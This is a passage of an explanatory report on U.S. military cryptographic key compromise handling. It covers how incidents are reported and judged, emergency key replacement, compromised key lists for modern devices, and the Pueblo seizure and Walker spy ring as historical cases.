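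A system that relies on people to report their own mistakes works only if they are not afraid to do so. The Navy says that commands should not discipline people for reporting an incident unless it resulted from their own wilful or gross neglect. It also asks for names only in personnel incidents. In other cases the report gives each person's duty position and clearance, although on a small ship the duty position may be enough to identify the sailor. The U.S. Air Force rules of 2000 called for every person's name, grade and citizenship, and for the inquiry officer to say who was accountable and whether they had been negligent.

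The protection is limited. The rule is worded as "should", and it leaves the command to decide what counts as gross neglect. It also covers people who report, so it may not have helped the *Shellback* sailor who walked out, because somebody else discovered the lapse. Still, it gives an honest clerk who finds a segment missing a reason to report it. The clerk might otherwise ask a friend to co-sign a destruction record, which would turn a forgivable loss into deliberate falsification and hide a possible theft.

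### Judging the incident

The controlling authority now has 24 hours to decide whether the *Shellback*'s key is compromised. The U.S. Navy allows two findings, "compromise" and "no compromise", and the authority must choose the more likely one based on the preponderance of the evidence. If the controlling authority caused the incident, the report goes to NCMS for action instead.

The Navy also gives controlling authorities ten working days from the initial report to send their assessments to NCMS and NSA, but doesn't explain how this fits with the shorter limits. Most likely, the authority must decide within 24 hours, 48 hours or five working days, and has longer to finish the paperwork, though a slow authority could read the rule as allowing ten working days to decide.

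Evaluators do not start from nothing. The Navy prescribes verdicts for the most common situations, and the Air Force had a nearly identical list.

| Situation | U.S. Navy 2017 | U.S. Air Force 1995 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Key is lost, or the crew believes it destroyed the key but has no record | Compromise | Compromise |
| Key goes missing and turns up later, in the wrong place or with no assurance of secure handling in between | Compromise | Compromise |
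| An unauthorised person had the chance to study or alter the key | Compromise | Compromise |
| A visitor was near the key but under escort, under observation or behind a physical barrier | No compromise | Not access, so no compromise |
| Someone with access to key is absent without leave | No compromise, unless there is evidence of theft, missing key or defection | Compromise cannot be ruled out, with the same exceptions |

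The presumption that lost key is compromised is stricter than the general test. Most missing segments are probably in a shredder bag or behind a cabinet, so on the balance of the evidence an evaluator would often find that no enemy has them. The presumption applies anyway. This makes sense because continuing to use a key that an enemy holds exposes everything the net sends, which is much worse than the expense and tedium of replacing it.

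The Navy concedes that judging is often subjective, even for experienced evaluators who have all the facts. For example, none of the prescribed verdicts quite fits the *Shellback*. The key was never missing, and nobody unauthorised is known to have touched it, since the sailor who stayed behind was on watch and had the clearance. The case for "no compromise" is that the room had a lock and a visitors' log, the inventory was complete and the future segments were still sealed in their canister.

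However, the segment in force was out of its packaging, and ten minutes is far longer than anyone needs to photograph it. The complete inventory is evidence that the tape wasn't stolen, but it would be complete even if the sailor had taken a picture, so it is no evidence about copying. A spy would submit the same report, so an evaluator who finds "no compromise" is in effect trusting the sailor. That is probably right in almost every such case, since very few cleared sailors are spies.

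The manual does not include a verdict. It has a sample closing message to the same ship that records "no compromise", but that message answers a report from July 2016, so it seems to concern a different lapse.

### The verdict the Navy dropped

The U.S. Air Force's rules of 1995 and 2000 had three verdicts. "Compromise" was for material that was irretrievably lost or had clearly reached an unauthorised person, and "no compromise" was for cases where the evidence clearly proved that the material had not been compromised. Everything in between was "compromise cannot be ruled out", meaning that someone could have got at the material but nobody could prove that they had. The *Shellback* case would probably have received this third verdict.

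Moving to a balance of probabilities means that doubtful cases are judged either compromises or not. If an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an enemy has a key, the verdict is "compromise cannot be ruled out" under the Air Force's definitions, but "no compromise" under the Navy's unless one of the presumptions applies.

A 30 percent chance is usually more than enough to justify a new key. If replacement costs C, and continuing to use a stolen key would cost L, the net should change key whenever the chance p that it is stolen satisfies

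p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the loss from a compromise would be twenty times the cost of replacing the key, replacement is worthwhile once the probability of compromise exceeds 5 percent. A verdict that changes at 50 percent therefore wrongly favors keeping the key when that probability is between 5 and 50 percent.

The Air Force dealt with this by separating the verdict from the decision about recovery. Its evaluation guide treated the verdict as an administrative ruling and told authorities to start recovery as soon as possible, without waiting for it. A controlling authority that had replaced a key as a precaution did not have to find a compromise afterwards, and one that found a compromise did not have to replace the key if replacement was unwarranted or impossible. The U.S. Navy also lets a controlling authority warn the net or order a replacement while the facts are still uncertain, so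 the loss of the middle verdict need not leave a net exposed. The loss may matter more for the record, because a reader of the Navy's files cannot tell a confident "no compromise" from a close call.

One argument for allowing only two verdicts is that evaluators then have to choose. They can rarely prove that nobody copied a piece of tape, so if they have a middle option, they can use it for almost every case.

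It is unclear whether the Navy made the change itself or took it from the national rule on incidents. The change is incomplete, because the Navy still tells commands to send copies of unauthorised photographs to NSA if the verdict is "compromise" or "compromise cannot be ruled out".

The Air Force counted the unauthorised absence of anyone with access to COMSEC material as a personnel incident. Commanders sent an update every 30 days until the person came back, and then had an investigator or COMSEC manager question the person. The Navy requires a report only if material is missing or there is reason to suspect espionage or defection. It still requires an inventory of all the material the absent person could have reached, which would reveal a stolen canister but not a copied one.

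### Closing the case

NCMS opens a file on a U.S. Navy case when the first report arrives. In most cases, it simply closes the file 30 days after the last report. If the verdict is "compromise", the ship's senior headquarters, which is one of three fleet commands, can ask for a final report, due within 30 days, on the investigation and what the ship has done to prevent a repeat. One of the three, Fleet Forces Command, also controls the *Shellback*'s key, so the same headquarters could both judge whether the key was compromised and review the ship.

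By 2000 the U.S. Air Force went further, requiring a final report on every incident unless its monitoring office accepted an earlier one as sufficient. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, the commander had to appoint a disinterested officer, senior sergeant or civilian to conduct an inquiry uninterrupted by leave or other duties. The sample appointment letter gives the official 15 days from the initial report. The official could recommend a verdict, but the controlling authority made the decision and had to judge the incident again if the inquiry substantially changed the account of what had happened. The unit's major command had to say whether the corrective action was adequate before the monitoring office closed the case.

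When that office upgraded an incident to an "insecurity", the Air Force's term for an incident that endangered COMSEC material or transmissions, the 1995 rules let the major command appeal to Air Force headquarters. The unit also had to keep the material involved until the case closed, unless the controlling authority told it otherwise.

The Air Force probably learned more from each incident than the Navy does. But the prospect of a two-week inquiry also gives people a strong reason not to report an unlocked container.

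### What self-reporting misses

The system is good at detecting incidents that leave evidence for others to find, because it doesn't rely on the person at fault being honest. A missing canister still has an entry in the register, so the next inventory will probably reveal the loss. The next person to come along can see a damaged wrapper, expired key or an unlocked safe. The U.S. Navy also tells any unit that detects an incident to report it, whoever was at fault, so the recipients of a badly packed shipment usually report the sender.

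Incident reporting is bad at finding a trusted person who copies key and puts the original back. Unauthorised copying is a listed physical incident with the shortest reporting deadline, but the deadline starts at discovery, and careful copying leaves no sign to discover. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*, the Soviet Union read American naval messages between 1967 and 1983 without the users knowing, just as the German navy had been unaware of British codebreakers in the Second World War. The American leak came from the Walker spy ring.

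Two-person integrity is the main defence against someone copying a key, so ten minutes alone with one is worth reporting to NSA. One such report means very little, but several that involve the same watch section might show a pattern, and someone has to be looking for it. The U.S. Air Force argued in 1995 that even a minor incident can reveal a weakness in procedures or people when it is compared with other reports.

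Under U.S. Army Europe's procedure, a counterintelligence office in the 66th Military Intelligence Group examined reported incidents for signs of a foreign intelligence service and sent in a counterintelligence unit if it found any. In suspected espionage cases involving key, that office, rather than the controlling authority, decided whether to replace the key. One advantage is that counterintelligence officers can weigh the risk that a sudden key change will alert the spy. The Navy sends the Naval Criminal Investigative Service a copy of reports on lost classified material, but a lapse like the *Shellback*'s involves no loss, and the sample report does not list the service as an addressee.

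### Audits and missing numbers

The U.S. government counts COMSEC incidents, but the figures do not appear to be public. NCMS includes the Navy's figures in its yearly reports to NSA. The U.S. Air Force compiled a summary every six months showing the number of incidents and their main causes, but it left out personnel incidents, so the commands reading it had no figures for the most dangerous category.

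The most recent outside check is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024). It covered the seven Defense Department offices among the 22 across the government that keep central records of COMSEC material. The inspectors asked for inventories and incident reports, interviewed staff from all seven offices, and visited sites in South Korea and Hawaii in early 2024. They found that all seven offices complied with the national instructions, including CNSSI 4003 on incident reporting, and made no recommendations.

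This is only mildly reassuring, because the evaluation covered encryption equipment more than key and tested whether the offices had and followed the right procedures. An office can follow every procedure while units below it fail to notice losses or choose not to report them. The inspector general withheld the full report, even in redacted form, because it contained too much controlled information.

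Hernandez (2025) writes in *The Army's Communications Security audit and inspection program* that a team of nine civilians inspects every Army COMSEC account once every two years and counts all its key and equipment. The most common findings include failures to document destruction accurately, carry out or record inventories properly, and account for material. Hernandez doesn't say how frequent these failures are, so they might affect a twentieth of accounts or half of them.

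The list matters because those records reveal losses. If a unit often fills in its destruction records wrongly, a missing signature will look like another clerical error, and a clerk can more easily hide having kept a segment. With audits every two years, a loss that only an auditor would notice also goes undetected for about a year on average. By then, an enemy could have read every message sent under a daily, weekly or monthly key.

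Civilian audits add little. *Audit of NRC's Communications Security Program*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General, recommended written emergency plans, annual reviews of those plans and a better maintenance contract for secure fax machines, but gave no incident counts with those recommendations.

Even a published total would be hard to interpret. A service that reports 500 incidents a year may be careless, or it may have diligent inspectors and clerks who trust the promise not to punish them. Comparing reports with later audit findings would help to distinguish these cases. If an audit of 100 accounts found 40 reportable incidents and the units had already reported 30 of them, the reporting rate for incidents that auditors can see would be about 75 percent. The Army has the data for such an estimate, since its auditors analyse every discrepancy for an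 annual report to headquarters. The estimate would not cover key that someone had copied and put back.

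## Replacing a compromised key

The controlling authority can limit what an enemy reads with a stolen key by ordering stations to change key or by telling them to use the old one as little as possible. A U.S. Navy annex for controlling authorities describes the options and gives a sample message for each.

### Regular, irregular and emergency supersession

Supersession is the point at which a key or edition is no longer eligible for use. Most keys follow regular supersession, in which the controlling authority sets each edition's date in advance and stations change over on that date without further orders. Irregular supersession has no fixed date and depends on use. For example, technicians may keep using an off-air maintenance key until its tape wears out.

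Emergency supersession is an unplanned change to the schedule for replacing keys, usually because of a compromise. The controlling authority orders it. The U.S. Air Force gave its controlling authorities this power over the key they managed.

### Warning the net or changing the key

While the controlling authority is deciding whether to replace a key, or if it cannot replace the key soon, it may declare a hazardous condition (HAZCON). This is a written warning to all holders that the key may be compromised, with instructions to minimize traffic on it. The controlling authority must say when the warning will end. If there is substantial evidence of a compromise, the authority may skip the warning and order the replacement immediately.

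In the U.S. Navy's sample warning, the controlling authority lists two lost keys by edition and segment. It tells aircrews and other users that they may keep using both keys but should be aware of the loss. The sample omits the request to send less that the annex calls for, so an operator who read only the message might carry on as usual.

A warning takes little effort, and the net uses up no reserve key if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But it may reduce the harm by less than it reduces traffic. Suppose a net normally sends 200 messages a day and cuts this to 20. Over three days, an eavesdropper with the key reads 60 messages instead of 600, but those 60 are the ones senders thought too urgent to hold back.

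Headquarters must also send the warning by another secure route, because if it uses the compromised key, the thief learns that the Navy has discovered the loss. The thief might guess this anyway when the traffic suddenly goes quiet, which is a problem if investigators are trying to catch a spy. In the U.S. Army in Europe, a counterintelligence office decided on supersession in such cases and informed the controlling authority when it judged this appropriate. The controlling authority could therefore be running a net without knowing that investigators doubted its key.

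### What determines how fast a net can change

Before announcing a new key, a controlling authority must coordinate with NSA, the Navy's monitoring office (NCMS) and the offices that distribute key, so that they can adjust each station's allowance and start sending replacements. The U.S. Navy has NCMS and NSA weigh the practical limits, presumably because they know what is in stock. They consider whether the key is physical or electronic, how many reserve editions the users hold, how quickly NSA can produce more, how quickly distributors can deliver it, and how long it will take to notify every station and put the new key into use.

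The speed of replacement usually depends most on the reserve edition. If every station has an untouched one in its safe, the net can switch as soon as everyone has been told, which might take a day. If the thief took the reserve as well, NSA may have to make a new edition and couriers may have to carry it to ships at sea. A burglar who empties a safe therefore also gets more traffic encrypted under the current key, because the net takes longer to stop using it.

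Electronic key can be sent without couriers, but headquarters may have sent the original key to a mobile unit through a chain of relay stations, some of which have since moved away. The controlling authority has to allow time to rebuild the chain before it orders the change.

### A sample order, line by line

In the Navy's sample order, a crew has lost a Simple Key Loader, a handheld device that stores electronic keys and loads them into encryption equipment. The crew has also lost the crypto-ignition key, a separate token that unlocks the loader. Losing only the token normally counts as a practice dangerous to security, provided the crew promptly makes the device stop recognising it. Anyone who finds both can probably use the keys inside the loader, and in the sample NSA has judged the incident a compromise.

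The controlling authority orders every station to stop using edition IX of a daily key at 0001 GMT on 7 March 2007. Edition IY takes over from 7 to 31 March, and edition IZ covers April. Stations begin IY at segment 7 and destroy the unused segments 1 to 6. The U.S. Navy does not give the original schedule, but since each edition lasts a month, it probably assigned IX to March, IY to April and IZ to May.

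| Edition | Probable original dates | Dates under the order | Segments nobody will use under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IX | 1–31 March | 1–6 March | 25 (segments 7 to 31) |
| IY | 1–30 April | 7–31 March | 6 (segments 1 to 6) |
| IZ | 1–31 May | 1–30 April | 1 (segment 31) |

Starting at segment 7 keeps each segment number the same as the day of the month. The controlling authority could instead have told stations to start at segment 1 and run the edition into early April, which would have saved six days of key. Operators would then have had to remember that segment 1 meant 7 March, and some would have loaded the wrong segment.

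One crew's loss shortened the reserve of every station on the net by a month. On the morning of 7 March, a station holding all three editions had enough key to last until 31 May, or 86 days. After the order, it had enough until 30 April, or 55 days. NSA must now deliver the edition it had planned for June by the start of May. The Navy warns account managers that an emergency supersession generally has a "cascading effect" on future editions, so the dates on their workstations may be wrong.

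A second loss soon afterwards would be much worse. If another loader holding edition IY disappeared on 20 March, the net could switch to IZ, but the stations would run out of key on 1 April unless new editions arrived by then.

The sample warning and the sample order name the same editions, so they may describe a single loss. The warning lists segments 2 to 31 of IX as missing. If a thief had the loader from 2 March, he could read the net's traffic for five days, until the change on 7 March.

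The loader also held a second key, edition PJ, which the controlling authority explicitly leaves in force. The authority's stated reason is a "bridge" between the last day of one month and the first day of the next, but the Navy does not explain this. Perhaps the edition runs across the end of the month, so changing it on 7 March would disrupt the schedule. Stations would therefore keep using a key that had been in a lost loader, and the sample order does not repeat the earlier warning about it.

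Crews must destroy superseded key within 12 hours of receiving an emergency order, or on the next working day if, for example, the office is closed for a long holiday. Taken literally, the rule would make a crew that received this order on 5 March destroy a key it needed until 7 March, so crews presumably count the 12 hours from when the change takes effect.

Sometimes the controlling authority replaces only a few future segments in a canister. Because the tape comes out in order, a crew cannot remove a replaced segment, such as segment 20, without first removing the segments before it. The Navy puts the canister in a plastic bag with a copy of the order, or fastens the order around it with a rubber band, so that nobody loads the replaced segment by mistake. Crews delete the equivalent electronic segment from their loaders.

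Making sure every station gets the order matters more here than prompt destruction. A ship that misses it will load segment 7 of IX on 7 March and be unable to talk to headquarters. That is inconvenient but safe, because the crew will notice and ask why. If two ships miss the order, they can still talk to each other in the compromised key, and neither may realise anything is wrong.

### Getting new key to every station

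Some stations may not hold the next edition. The U.S. Navy gives controlling authorities several ways to supply them, or to continue without them.

| Route | What the station needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted key sent over a Defense Department data network | Network access, and a way to decrypt the key | Useless if the thief can decrypt it too |
| Rekeying or transfer by radio | A working link and a sound key-encryption key | Relay stations may have moved |
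| Transfer between loaders over a secure telephone | A compatible telephone and loader | Staff at both ends must take part |
| A loader carried by hand | Someone able to reach the station | Slow, and creates another loader to lose |
| Early use of a future edition | The edition already in the safe | Uses up reserve and leaves out stations without it |

Over-the-air rekeying puts the new traffic key directly into the distant encryption equipment. In over-the-air transfer, headquarters sends the new key across an encrypted link without changing that link's own key. The receiving crew can then load the new key into other equipment or pass it to another ship. Transfer is therefore more useful when one net is compromised and another is still secure.

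The Navy wants the commanders of carrier strike groups and amphibious groups to set up radio nets that can rekey over the air. Each ship starts with a key-encryption key, and the group generates its own traffic keys and sends them out by radio. The group can then replace a stolen traffic key without waiting for NSA to print a new edition. The 2017 manual no longer includes the detailed procedures and refers readers to NSA guides on a classified network.

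A hand-carried loader needs the same protection as the keys inside it whenever its ignition key is inserted or within reach. Sending key to another unit normally requires the controlling authority's consent, because a ship that copies its key for another ship without asking adds a holder the authority does not know about.

Suppose that in the net of a headquarters and four ships, every station except one ship holds the next edition of the key. The controlling authority can switch the other four stations at once and leave that ship off the net, perhaps for a few days, until someone gets the key to it. Or it can keep all five stations on a key that an enemy may hold, so that the ship can stay in touch. The right choice depends on what the ship is doing.

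### The key that carries the new key

Radio rekeying fails if the thief also has the key-encryption key, for example because a stolen loader held both keys. He can then decrypt each new traffic key just as the ships do, so the replacement is compromised before any station uses it.

Headquarters could change the traffic key every day in this way without ever cutting off the thief's access. This might be worse than doing nothing, because operators who think the net is safe will go back to sending everything over it.

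When a key-encryption key is stolen, headquarters must first give each ship a new one by a route that does not depend on the stolen key, such as a sealed tape from the ship's safe, a courier, or a secure telephone with its own keys. It can send new traffic keys by radio only after that. A net that relies on over-the-air rekeying therefore still needs a physical reserve of keys, or at least a second independent link, in case its key-encryption key is stolen.

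A compromise can also spread between nets. If headquarters used a compromised circuit last week to transfer a traffic key for a different net, that key is compromised too, and the second net's members may not know. Finding such cases depends on records. The U.S. Navy requires commands that generate, relay or transfer electronic key to log it, but not stations that only receive key through over-the-air rekeying. Failing to keep the log is classed only as a "practice dangerous to security", which is reported no higher than the commanding officer. That seems lenient, because without the log a controlling authority may not know which other keys to replace.

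### When the net cannot replace its key

If the controlling authority decides that a key needs replacing but cannot replace it in time, it has a choice of last resorts.

The controlling authority can extend the cryptoperiod of an uncompromised key. In the sample warning, the missing segments of edition IX begin at number 2, perhaps because the crew had already used segment 1 and deleted it from the loader. If the controlling authority had learned of the loss on 1 March, it could have told every station to stay on segment 1. The usual seven-day limit on extensions for machine systems would have let the net use that segment until the end of 8 March, a day after the sample order brings in edition IY. The net could then have changed editions without using any of the stolen keys.

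This works only if the controlling authority acts before the next key change. Once the stations have moved to segment 2 and destroyed their copies of segment 1, they have no uncompromised key to return to. This method also puts eight days of traffic under one key, so a second theft would expose more of it. Still, for a net with daily keys, it may be the best quick response when a thief has future segments but not the current one.

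The controlling authority can also suspend the net until new key arrives. This stops the exposure, but people who need to talk may turn to something less secure. Only an enemy with the key can read the net's traffic, whereas anyone with a suitable receiver can listen to a plain voice channel. Closing the net therefore improves security only if its users have another encrypted circuit or are willing to stay silent.

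The final option is to keep using the compromised key. The U.S. Navy allows this when the key will expire before an emergency replacement could take effect, when a change would seriously harm operations, or when there is no replacement. The key should stay in use only if the net is critical to the mission. The controlling authority must alert the members by any secure means available and tell them to keep transmissions on the key to a minimum.

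The first of those conditions is often harmless. If a thief has photographed only today's segment and it expires at midnight, an emergency order that takes two days to carry out would waste a good edition without protecting any traffic. The other two conditions are harder to judge. The commander who most wants to avoid a disruptive key change is likely to be in the middle of an operation, when the enemy gains most from reading the traffic. An operator told to send only essential messages must decide which ones are essential without knowing whether anyone is listening.

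### Reviewing what the enemy may have read

When warranted, the controlling authority orders a traffic review, in which staff examine messages encrypted with the compromised key. The review covers record traffic, which consists of formal messages that stations keep copies of. Most voice conversations leave no text, so on a radio telephone net the staff may have to rely on what people remember saying.

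The annex does not describe how to do a review, but much of the method follows from the problem. The staff need the earliest date on which someone could have taken the key, which may be well before the crew noticed the loss. If a crew last saw a loader on 2 March and reported it missing on 4 March, the review has to start from 2 March. It also has to include any older traffic that the keys in the loader can decrypt. If nobody had deleted February's segments from the loader, the review would have to cover February's traffic too.

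The staff then assume that the enemy has read every message in that period and ask what should change. A convoy can take another route, but a list of a ship's defects stays useful to an enemy until someone repairs them. The staff should look especially hard for messages that carried other keys, passwords or authentication codes, since those let the enemy read or imitate more than the original net.

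A review can't prove that the enemy read any of the messages, and assuming they did is probably too pessimistic in most cases. But reading a week of old messages is a small burden compared with the risk of sending a ship along a route the enemy already knows.

### Blocking a modern key

With modern key, NSA can often shut out a single device by adding its key's number to the compromised key list, if the command's incident report includes that number. The device's legitimate user then needs a new key for the same partition, a group of users whose devices can connect securely to one another, but the other members don't have to change anything.

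A ship whose key is compromised can rejoin the network as soon as it loads a spare. The U.S. Navy recommends giving users at least two modern keys for each network, with spares in a second storage device, and tells deploying units to order at least ten copies of each, all with different numbers. If a missing loader held all ten keys, NSA has to block all ten numbers and the ship has to order more.

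Record-keeping is also essential. When technicians put a key into a secure module for an Iridium satellite phone, the account manager should note the key's number and the terminal's serial number, so that NSA knows what to block if the phone disappears. Until then, the module offers some protection by erasing its key after four wrong guesses at a four-digit code. A thief who guesses at random has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting in.

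The list of compromised keys works only on equipment that has received it. NSA's central facility sends it to the Navy's secure desk telephones when they call in for a new key, which they must do at least once a year. A telephone that has not called since NSA blocked a key would presumably still accept that key, unless it receives the list from other telephones or by another route.

Suppose a thief steals a telephone and its card on 1 March, NSA blocks the key the next day, and the key expires on 31 August. A telephone that calls in on 10 March is exposed for nine days. One that last called in January and waits a full year to call again would accept the stolen key until it expired, six months after the theft. If the telephones' yearly calls are spread evenly through the year, the average telephone would accept it for about four and a half months. A controlling headquarters could cut this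 to a few days by telling everyone to call in at once, but the calls would keep the central facility's line busy.

NSA's central facility won't renew a blocked key, so the thief's access ends when the key expires, at most about a year after NSA produced it. A telephone that does have the list shows its user that the distant terminal contains a compromised key. The user must report this to NSA as an incident, and the report could help NSA learn that someone is trying to use the stolen telephone, and roughly when.

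The Iridium module is a harder case because it cannot receive new keys over the air, so a user has to load them by hand every year. If the list is sent only with rekeying calls, the module would not get it that way.

Honest users' keys can also end up on the compromised key list, because NSA may block a key if an account fails to send a receipt or answer a query about a delivery. The device then loses service and can't renew its key until someone sorts out the paperwork. This is a sensible precaution against key stolen in transit, but a ship could lose a circuit because a clerk forgot to send a receipt.

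In extreme cases, such as when nobody knows which keys a thief took, blocking individual numbers is not enough. The command authority may then have to create a new closed partition, restricted to a particular group of users, and replace every member's key. User representatives need permission to order key for the new partition, and allied forces may take longer to get theirs. The U.S. Navy advises suspending operations until everyone has new key. Modern key then loses much of its advantage over a shared tape, since every member must change.

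If replacing a compromised modern key is impossible or would do serious harm, members may keep using it, but they should limit what they send to its holder. They can still communicate freely among themselves, whereas on a traditional net the warning has to cover everyone.

### Testing the plan

A controlling authority must have a replacement plan and know which supply channels serve the net and how the net's equipment can send and receive electronic key. The U.S. Navy advises testing the plan because, it warns, an unscheduled rekey of a large net is "extremely difficult".

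Much of the difficulty of replacing a compromised key comes from the size of the net. Suppose each station independently has a 98 percent chance of receiving an emergency order and carrying it out correctly on time. The chance that every station succeeds is 90 percent in a net of five, but 13 percent in a net of 100, where two stations on average will be on the wrong key. In a net of 400, complete success is almost impossible, and about eight stations will need help at the same time, possibly without a working circuit to request it.

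The plan also needs to cover stations that fail to change key. It should give them a second circuit for reaching headquarters, name a nearby unit that can pass them the key, and state who decides when the net stops waiting for them. These details are hard to get right without practice, because a telephone number may be out of date or the neighbouring ship may have a loader that doesn't fit.

Testing can use up reserve key, which may explain why the Navy recommends it rather than requiring it. A full drill on a live net in the first week of the month would use up reserve key at every station, just as the sample order did. A controlling authority can avoid this by drilling with exercise key, which NSA supplies for practice. Such a drill would show whether the order reaches everyone and whether the operators follow it, but not whether NSA could make a new edition and get it to a ship at sea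 before the old reserve ran out.

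## Three losses of live keys: the Pueblo, the Walker ring and the EP-3

Drills can test whether an order to replace keys reaches every station, but only a real loss shows how much an enemy gets before the stations comply. Three American losses have left an unusually full public record. North Korea seized the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling keys to the Soviet Union at about the same time, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. In April 2001, a damaged Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft landed on a Chinese airfield with keys aboard. Commanders knew about the ship and the aircraft almost at once but did not learn about Walker for about seventeen years.

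### The Pueblo, 1968

Before the *Pueblo* left Japan, the Navy's command there ordered the crew to take only the cryptographic material the mission needed. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the mission needed four types of cipher machine and the keys for January, February and March 1968. The crew also had keys for November and December 1967, which it did not need.

The Navy required custodians to destroy superseded keys by the 15th of the following month. Its central office mailed the *Pueblo* a list authorising the destruction, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. Custodians were supposed to destroy the keys even if the list didn't arrive, so the *Pueblo*'s custodian should have destroyed the November key by 15 December and the December key by 15 January, eight days before the attack.

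On 23 January North Korean forces opened fire, and the Pueblo's crew began emergency destruction. They had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines with sledgehammers, a fire axe and smaller hammers, but mostly knocked components off the circuit boards and left the pieces on the deck. One KW-7, a teletype encryptor, lost its boards, but its chassis was undamaged. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble at least one working example of three of the four types of machine.

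Destroying the paper keys went no better. The sailors burning them had to move to the open deck because of smoke. Nobody was assigned to empty the safe that held most of the keys, and the men who helped did not know what they were handling. After about ten minutes of burning, gunfire wounded several of the men, one fatally, and the work almost stopped. Two bags of material meant to be thrown overboard stayed on the deck. Of 36 books of key cards, NSA could identify only two as destroyed, plus probably part of a third, so it presumed that North Korea had all the keys.

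On 24 January, the day after the seizure, the authorities told every holder of the compromised machine keys to stop using them immediately. They told holders of the tactical codes and authentication tables, which protect short-lived battlefield messages, to use them as little as possible until replacements arrived. This second instruction resembled a modern hazardous condition notice. By 1 March, 38 days after the seizure, the authorities had replaced all the reserve key.

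The loss of the Pueblo had effects far beyond the ship. One of its KW-7 key lists for January seems to have been the Navy's worldwide emergency backup, and the Navy distributed 1,800 copies of that list.

The January keys exposed traffic from 1 to 24 January, but they added little to what North Korea learned from the main intelligence broadcast, because the Pueblo's crew had already decrypted the messages from 5 to 23 January and North Korea captured the printed copies. The old keys did more harm. In January 1968 officials assumed that an experienced custodian had destroyed them as required. They learned otherwise only when they debriefed the crew, whom North Korea had held for eleven months.

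| System | Old key aboard | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| KW-37 intelligence broadcast | November and December | 26,000 to 28,000 |
| Eight KW-37 fleet broadcasts | November | About 65,000 |
| Eight KG-14 fleet broadcasts | November | About 21,000 |
| KL-47 off-line machine | 12 lists for November, 3 for December | 4,124 |
| KW-7 teletype | 5 lists for November, 2 for December | No count, but mostly "high" volume |

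NSA counted about 117,000 messages, excluding KW-7 traffic. In NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), deputy director Louis Tordella wrote that much of the broadcast material no longer existed by the time the crew came home, so nobody could review it to evaluate the damage.

The exposure therefore ran for 85 days, from 1 November to 24 January. Keys that the crew should already have destroyed accounted for 61 of those days, and no emergency order could have reduced that number. The authorities had no evidence that either set of keys had been destroyed, but they assumed that the current keys were compromised and that the old ones had been destroyed. The custodian had to report each destruction to higher headquarters, so a missing report might have revealed the problem in December. It is unclear whether anyone checked.

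NSA doubted that North Korea could exploit the old traffic, since it lacked the means to intercept and store American messages on that scale. The Soviet Union had the means, but to read the messages it would have needed both the keys from the *Pueblo* and recordings it had made months earlier.

### How bad was the Pueblo loss?

Tordella called the overall threat to American communications from the captured equipment "minimal" and saw no threat to future traffic in the four systems. NSA had designed the machines to stay secure after capture, so North Korea could not read new traffic without new keys, even with the hardware, the manuals and the crew's explanations under interrogation. The interrogations probably saved North Korean engineers three to six months of analysis.

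Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), from a website on naval cryptology, gives a much darker account. NSA reported in one assessment that up to 80 percent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard were compromised, and that the crew had made only 5 percent of the electronic gear unusable. An NSA historian later called the seizure "everyone's worst nightmare".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the *Pueblo* was a spy ship and most of the material it carried concerned intelligence the United States had collected from other countries. Losing that material could badly hurt American intelligence without compromising American ciphers. Tordella also expected the main long-term loss to be in intelligence, because other countries might copy the captured designs and make their own messages harder to read.

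His verdict did depend on one condition. He said that detailed knowledge of American practice would "greatly facilitate exploitation of key acquired from clandestine procurement". He signed the report on 28 July 1969, when Walker had already been selling keys for about a year and a half.

### The Walker ring, 1968 to 1985

Walker had access to keys because his job was to look after them. According to NSA's internal history of the period, a custodian had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and Walker copied the key cards before destroying them as required. Every few months he left the copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect.

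The Navy's destruction records were therefore accurate and its inventories matched, so an honest colleague had nothing to report.

In her Army master's thesis on the case, Major Laura Heath asked why the system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor", a passage quoted in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009). Whitecaps' *Masters Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) includes part of her answer. She concluded that the auditing methods could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". She also blamed cursory personnel investigations, the large number of people with access, and the division of responsibility among many organisations.

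Accounts differ on whether Walker sold old keys or future ones. NSA says the operation was built around used KW-7 key. But according to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014), the document that persuaded the KGB to take him on listed the next month's settings for the KL-47. The KGB's chief officer at the embassy judged it genuine by comparing it with NSA papers from another spy. Both accounts are probably right, because a custodian holds reserve editions as well as used ones, and Walker could copy either. But with months between deliveries, most keys would have expired by the time the KGB got them.

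The date Walker started spying is also uncertain. NSA puts his first contact with the Soviets in January 1968. Station HYPO says he walked into the Soviet embassy in late 1967 and left a package of KW-7 keys in the Virginia countryside in early January, just before North Korea seized the *Pueblo*.

### Why the machine and the key mattered together

To read a KW-7 message, the Soviets needed a recording of it, the key for that day, and either a working machine or a full understanding of its design. Their listening stations supplied the recordings and Walker supplied the keys. Although there is no direct evidence, NSA says ample indirect evidence suggests that a KW-7 from the *Pueblo* went to a research centre south of Moscow, where engineers presumably used it to read the recordings.

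Before the *Pueblo* was captured, U.S. forces had lost eight KW-7s in Southeast Asia, and NSA presumed that enemies had obtained four of them, so the ship was not the only possible source. The *Pueblo* added a machine with repair manuals and technicians to explain them. The Soviets would probably have worked out the KW-7 eventually, so the capture may have saved them time more than it made the operation possible.

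NSA judged the loss of the KL-47 unimportant partly because the Soviets almost certainly understood the machine already. In recent operations they had tried to get its key lists and rotors but had shown no interest in the machine itself. This was a reasonable argument about the machine, but it also meant that the Soviets were looking for people who could sell them keys, and that they could use the keys as soon as they had them.

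### Why changing the key did not help

Daily key changes did not stop Walker, because he copied one key after another. The keys remained useful after they expired, because the Soviets had recordings of traffic encrypted with them and these nets had no forward secrecy.

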